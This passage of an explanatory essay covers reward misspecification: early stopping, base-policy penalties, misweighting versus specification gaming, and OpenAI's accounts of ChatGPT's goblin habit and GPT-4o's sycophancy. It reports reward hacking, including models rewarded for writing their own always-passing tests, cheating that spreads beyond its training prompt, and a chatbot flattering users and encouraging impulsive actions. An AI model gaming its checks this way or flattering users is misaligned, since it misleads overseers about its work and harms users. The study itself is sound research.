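On the way to Rush, the fighter can improve its win rate without losing health, so both rewards rise. After that, it can keep more health only by winning less often, which raises the written reward but lowers the true one.

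The true reward can fall only if its direction is more than 90 degrees from the direction of change. A designer who knows that the written and true rewards are at most 18 degrees apart can therefore continue safely while the direction of change stays within 72 degrees of the written reward. This rule allows the move to Rush, at 45 degrees, but not the move from Rush to Defensive, at 79 degrees, so the fighter stays at Rush.

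Early stopping needs a good bound on the angle. For a misweighted reward, the designer can calculate one from the range of weights that seem plausible, but that range doesn't account for missing terms. In the Covid task, adding political cost with a weight of 10 changes the direction of the reward by 45 degrees, if all the terms are on the same scale. A designer who had never thought of political cost would have assumed a much smaller angle and continued training for too long.

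Whether early stopping helps also depends on the order in which the agent discovers behaviours. If training had taken the fighter straight from its untrained play to Defensive, both rewards would have risen throughout, and early stopping would not have produced Rush. Stopping early limits the damage from a wrong weight, but retraining with the right one gives a better fighter.

### Staying close to behaviour that already works

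Skalse and colleagues' definition is hard to use because it treats nearly every proxy as hackable. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead compare agents with a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. In their definition, a proxy must correlate positively with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on this proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

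Average speed passes the first test because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. The correlation no longer holds when a car stops permanently on the slip road, which human drivers almost never do. Pan and colleagues had also found that the proxy and true rewards stayed positively correlated in most of their tasks, even where optimising the proxy did harm.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the agent spends more time in situations the base policy rarely visits. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

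| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

The last column gives the result of training directly on the true reward. The penalty closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and that result in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 per cent in the Covid task. Keeping the agent near the base policy prevented the worst behaviour, but gave it no information about the political cost that the proxy left out.

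The penalty has its own weight, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. They instead train the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy.

One version of their method suits a designer who trusts the terms but not the weights. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms and prepares the agent for the worst plausible weights. This version did best when the researchers tested it on rewards built from the assumed terms, and its performance declined when the test rewards used terms it had not seen in training. At least in these simulations, then, uncertainty about weights is easier to guard against than uncertainty about terms.

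With all such methods, it is difficult to choose a base policy when the goal is style. A designer who wants an unusual fighter wants behaviour that ordinary play doesn't contain. If the base policy reflects ordinary play, a strong penalty for departing from it will suppress the style along with the exploits.

### Specification gaming or ordinary misweighting?

An agent that plays in an unwanted style may be exploiting a bad reward term or just following the wrong weights. The designer can often tell which by comparing the wanted and observed play on each term separately. For example, if the reward is the win rate plus w times the health kept, the designer would compare the win rates of the two styles of play, then the health each keeps.

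| Play | Win rate | Health kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted: blocks and counterattacks | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Observed, first case: keeps its distance | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Observed, second case: repeats one unblockable kick | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In the first case, the play the designer wants wins more but keeps less health. It scores higher whenever w, the weight on health, is below 0.75, so the designer can lower w. This is ordinary misweighting, because the fighter protected its health as asked, but more than the designer wanted.

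In the second case, the observed play scores higher on both terms, so the wanted play scores lower under any positive weights. The designer needs to add another term, perhaps for variety, or change the game so that the kick can be blocked. This is specification gaming, and something similar happened in Horizon Forbidden West, where one reward counted destroyed machine parts as well as cleanly detached ones.

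Passing this comparison does not guarantee that retuning will work, because a third style may score higher than both at the new weight. Failing to find good weights also doesn't prove that a term is wrong. For example, no weight on health selects the Mixed fighter, even if the designer cares only about winning and health.

The two categories also overlap. Pan and colleagues define reward hacking as the gaming of misspecified rewards, which include misweighted ones. Their lane-change penalty was merely too small, yet the true reward fell sharply as agents became more capable. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether a result counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. For example, a Defensive fighter scores 0.80 when the true weight is 0.5. This is reward hacking if the base policy, the studio's existing fighter, scores 0.85, but a disappointing improvement if it scores 0.70.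 How bad the result is doesn't determine whether the designer should change a weight or a term.

### Correcting the proxy or hiding its faults

When a designer adjusts a weight until an observed fault disappears, the new weight meets one more condition than the old one did. In the boat example, a loop seen 50 steps from the finish shows that the finishing reward must exceed 15.6. Setting it to 20 makes every race from that part of the course look right. The loop 100 steps away still yields as much reward as before, and the designer now has less reason to look for it.

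Retuning fixes the reward when a wrong weight caused the problem. If the robot's owner raises the kitchen weight to 3 and the bedroom weight to 1.5, the reward becomes correct for every combination of rooms, including untested ones. The finishing reward only makes finishing score higher than one particular loop, while rewarding each target only once removes the reason to loop.

Designers can test whether new weights have fixed a fault or only hidden it. Before tuning, they can set aside some opponents and arenas, and test the agent on them only after the fault has disappeared from the others. They should also train one agent for longer and with a larger network than the trial agents, because the sharp changes that Pan and colleagues found appeared as agents became more capable. If the fault returns in either test, the new weight has probably hidden it. A high score on the written reward cannot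 replace these tests, as the flailing walkers in the BIRD study showed. Once designers have retuned in response to the reserved cases, they need new ones, because the reward may now fit those cases too closely, just as hand-tuned rewards often fit one learning algorithm too closely.

Automatic detection is a weaker safeguard. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from a trusted agent's. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. One detector scored 81 and 89 per cent on two misweighted traffic rewards, but 53 per cent when the reward used speed instead of journey time and 45 per cent in the Covid task. Every detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. Such a detector would also rate a new style as suspicious, because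 it differs from the old one.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that ad-hoc patches are not enough for language models. They hypothesise that any reward compresses a complicated objective into a simple score, so very different answers can get the same score, and strong training finds the ones that are easiest to produce. They suggest that this unifies many earlier findings. The hypothesis applies to patches that leave the compression in place, such as changing only a term's weight. A new term that separates two kinds of answer adds information to the reward, but the designer must first notice that the answers differ.

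## Style rewards in language models: two traced failures

Outsiders can rarely trace a chatbot's odd habit to the reward behind it. OpenAI has published explanations of two such habits in ChatGPT, frequent mentions of goblins and a tendency to flatter. The goblin mentions came from a reward meant to encourage a playful style, which also favoured words for creatures. OpenAI attributes the flattery mainly to a new reward and other changes that upset the balance among existing rewards.

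### How developers train a chatbot's tone

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, several scorers rate the model's own answers. Some predict which answer people would prefer, some predict how users will react, and others grade the answer against written criteria. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and that the relative weights of the rewards shape the final behaviour.

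OpenAI doesn't publish those weights, but researchers at Meta published theirs for one experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They trained three versions of a Llama model with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts, keeping the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3.

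In a test with real users, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent at 0.3. Users leave hearts on only about one message in a thousand, so the larger increase is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The change in tone was much easier to see, as the answers became more "positive and bubbly". Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the larger weight.

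Optimizing too strongly for hearts also produced repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart to close a conversation warmly, so the reward model had probably learned to predict hearts after goodbyes. Its average scores for ten earlier models had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts those models received, so it predicted hearts well, but hearts measure something narrower than the quality of an answer.

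The weights in this experiment also work differently from those in a simple sum because each scorer had its own set of prompts. They seem to balance three training tasks instead of three scores for the same answer. If so, a gushing answer to a prompt from the hearts set loses no reward for being unhelpful, although a separate penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

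### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company first saw clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but the increases didn't seem alarming.

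A few months later, the habit was hard to miss in GPT-5.4. The Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* reported three mentions of goblins in four messages, including a warning about "legal goblins".

ChatGPT users could choose a personality. The system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) for one of these, called Nerdy, instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

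The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. The company compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

This figure shows how often the reward favoured creature words, but not by how much. It also doesn't prove that the words caused the higher reward, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again. The distinction matters less for training, because the algorithm makes everything in a highly scored answer more likely, including words that didn't affect the score.

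Even a slight preference can build up. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, and each training update raises the odds of a mention by 1 per cent. After 500 updates the odds are 145 times as high, and about one answer in 70 mentions a goblin.

Other scorers have had similar side effects. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), using one kind of automatic scoring to train a small model to write stories raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6. Models trained on their own judgements of their stories inserted stray non-English tokens into them.

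### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. This is compatible with the heavy concentration of mentions in Nerdy responses. For example, the share of answers mentioning goblins might rise tenfold in both groups, from 1 to 10 per cent of Nerdy answers and from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of all others. If Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of the total, they would then account for 72 per cent of the answers that mention goblins.

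The increase varied more between personalities in the finished product. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, in which mentions rose by 3,881 per cent in Nerdy, 737 per cent in Quirky and 265 per cent in Friendly, but fell in Efficient and Professional. The Efficient and Professional prompts may have suppressed the habit, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 could also differ in many other ways.

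OpenAI describes a feedback loop that spread the habit further. The reward made playful answers more common, and some of these contained creature words. The model then wrote more answers with creature words during training. Developers reused some of its output as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate those words. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use a reward, so restricting the Nerdy reward to Nerdy prompts could not stop this step.

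GPT-5.5 provides some evidence for the loop. It never launched with a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality. OpenAI found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. However, OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without these examples, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

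OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, not to mention the creatures unless clearly relevant.

PC Gamer criticizes this instruction as a "band aid". That is fair for GPT-5.5, since the habit returns if a user removes the instruction, but the changes to the reward and data address the cause in later models. The filter, however, catches only words that somebody has thought to list.

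### Experiments on where a style spreads

The goblin case inspired an independent experiment. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on thousands of answers that all mentioned a goblin. Every answer in a training run came with the same system prompt, and the researchers then counted how often the models mentioned goblins under other prompts. The models learned by imitating the training answers rather than from a reward.

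The training prompt strongly affected how far the habit spread to other prompts. When it described a nerdy, playful mentor, in words taken from OpenAI's own prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. When it said only "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely, and one model mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of answers under the training prompt and 39 per cent under others.

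Earlier training mattered too. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three specific training prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With the specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A model trained with a specific prompt showed the habit almost only under that prompt, unless it had already learned the habit without one. In that case, the prompted training raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. This fits OpenAI's loop, in which reused answers could make a habit part of the model's ordinary behaviour, and later personality training could then strengthen it everywhere.

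The 0.4 per cent figure can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that mentions rose almost equally with and without the Nerdy prompt, because OpenAI compared relative increases, while Zhao and colleagues measured percentage points. If a model originally mentioned goblins in one answer in 10,000, a rate of 0.4 per cent would be a fortyfold increase.

The researchers explain the pattern with a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when it has no special instructions. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from this default, and found that habits learned under more distant prompts tended to stay confined to those prompts. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other, over four habits and 15 training prompts. These correlations are strong enough to rank prompts roughly by risk, but not to predict how often goblins will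 appear under other prompts.

A further experiment used reinforcement learning but rewarded cheating instead of a style. The model solved programming problems and could earn full reward by writing its own test that always passed. It trained only under a prompt describing an expert programmer, and by the end it cheated in 49.8 per cent of answers under that prompt. It cheated in 41.8 per cent with no system prompt and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that told it not to cheat. A rewarded behaviour can therefore spread well beyond its training prompt, even without fine-tuning on the model's own answers.

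Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to stop a habit learned under one prompt from spreading to others. While the model trains under that prompt, a penalty discourages it from changing its answers when there is no system prompt. In the helpful-assistant experiment, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent without reducing them under the training prompt. In the programming experiment, it almost eliminated cheating under every prompt, including the training prompt. That is a good result when the habit is cheating, but a designer who wants to keep a rewarded style under its own prompt would need to check that the penalty doesn't remove it too.

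Another approach is to describe the unwanted trait in the training prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the model may then learn to show the trait only when a similar cue is present, although the trait can still appear to some extent without one. Those experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues tried the method with reinforcement learning, the model still cheated in 23 to 45 per cent of answers.

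The prompts used for the rest of the training data can also matter. In a test with a poetic style, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found more leakage when those examples shared one neutral prompt than when their prompts varied. A developer training a personality should therefore test for the style under many prompts, including unrelated ones.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Sycophancy is flattering or agreeing with users when the situation calls for something else. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

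In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

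A reward can lose influence even when its own weight stays the same. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.3, and three changes each add 0.12 in favour of flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.18 with any one change and by 0.06 with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.06. A developer who tests each change separately will not see this reversal.

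OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses among their measures, so they partly repeated the signal that the model had trained on. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

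The company then promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some models early. It said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in the reward.

Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, goes further in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down data often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But using only thumbs-down data might not solve the problem, since people can also give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth.

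Later research supports parts of OpenAI's explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human choices between answers. In one, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent. The difference was smaller in the other two, and often largest where agreement was appropriate. So people's choices favour agreement, but only weakly on average. These were comparisons between answers, though, and thumbs-up data from ChatGPT may be more strongly biased towards agreement.

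The researchers also trained a small Llama model with automatic judges whose criteria stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the criteria played down the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement more, by about 7 points on average across 14 models. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

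### A flawed scorer and a changed balance

The two failures need different repairs. The Nerdy reward tended to favour mentions of goblins as well as the playfulness it was meant to encourage. A smaller weight would have reduced both, so the repair had to start with the scorer.

GPT-4o's flattery looks more like misweighting, because the primary reward still favoured restraint and the earlier weights had produced a more acceptable model. But the thumbs-up reward was also an imperfect measure, since it records whether a user liked an answer, not whether the answer helped them. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction would change both what the reward measures and its weight.

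The goblins were also easier to measure than sycophancy, because a program could count the word once somebody suspected it. Detecting sycophancy requires judging whether the user deserved agreement. The automatic grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched the majority of three human raters on 92 per cent of 299 answers, so routine testing is possible, but the developer has to decide to look for sycophancy.

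Both accounts come from OpenAI, which trained the models, and outsiders cannot check them because it has not released the reward weights, the scorers or the training data. OpenAI does not say how many datasets the goblin audit covered or how large the difference in scores was. It calls its explanation of the GPT-4o update an early assessment. It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that reward and how much from the other changes.
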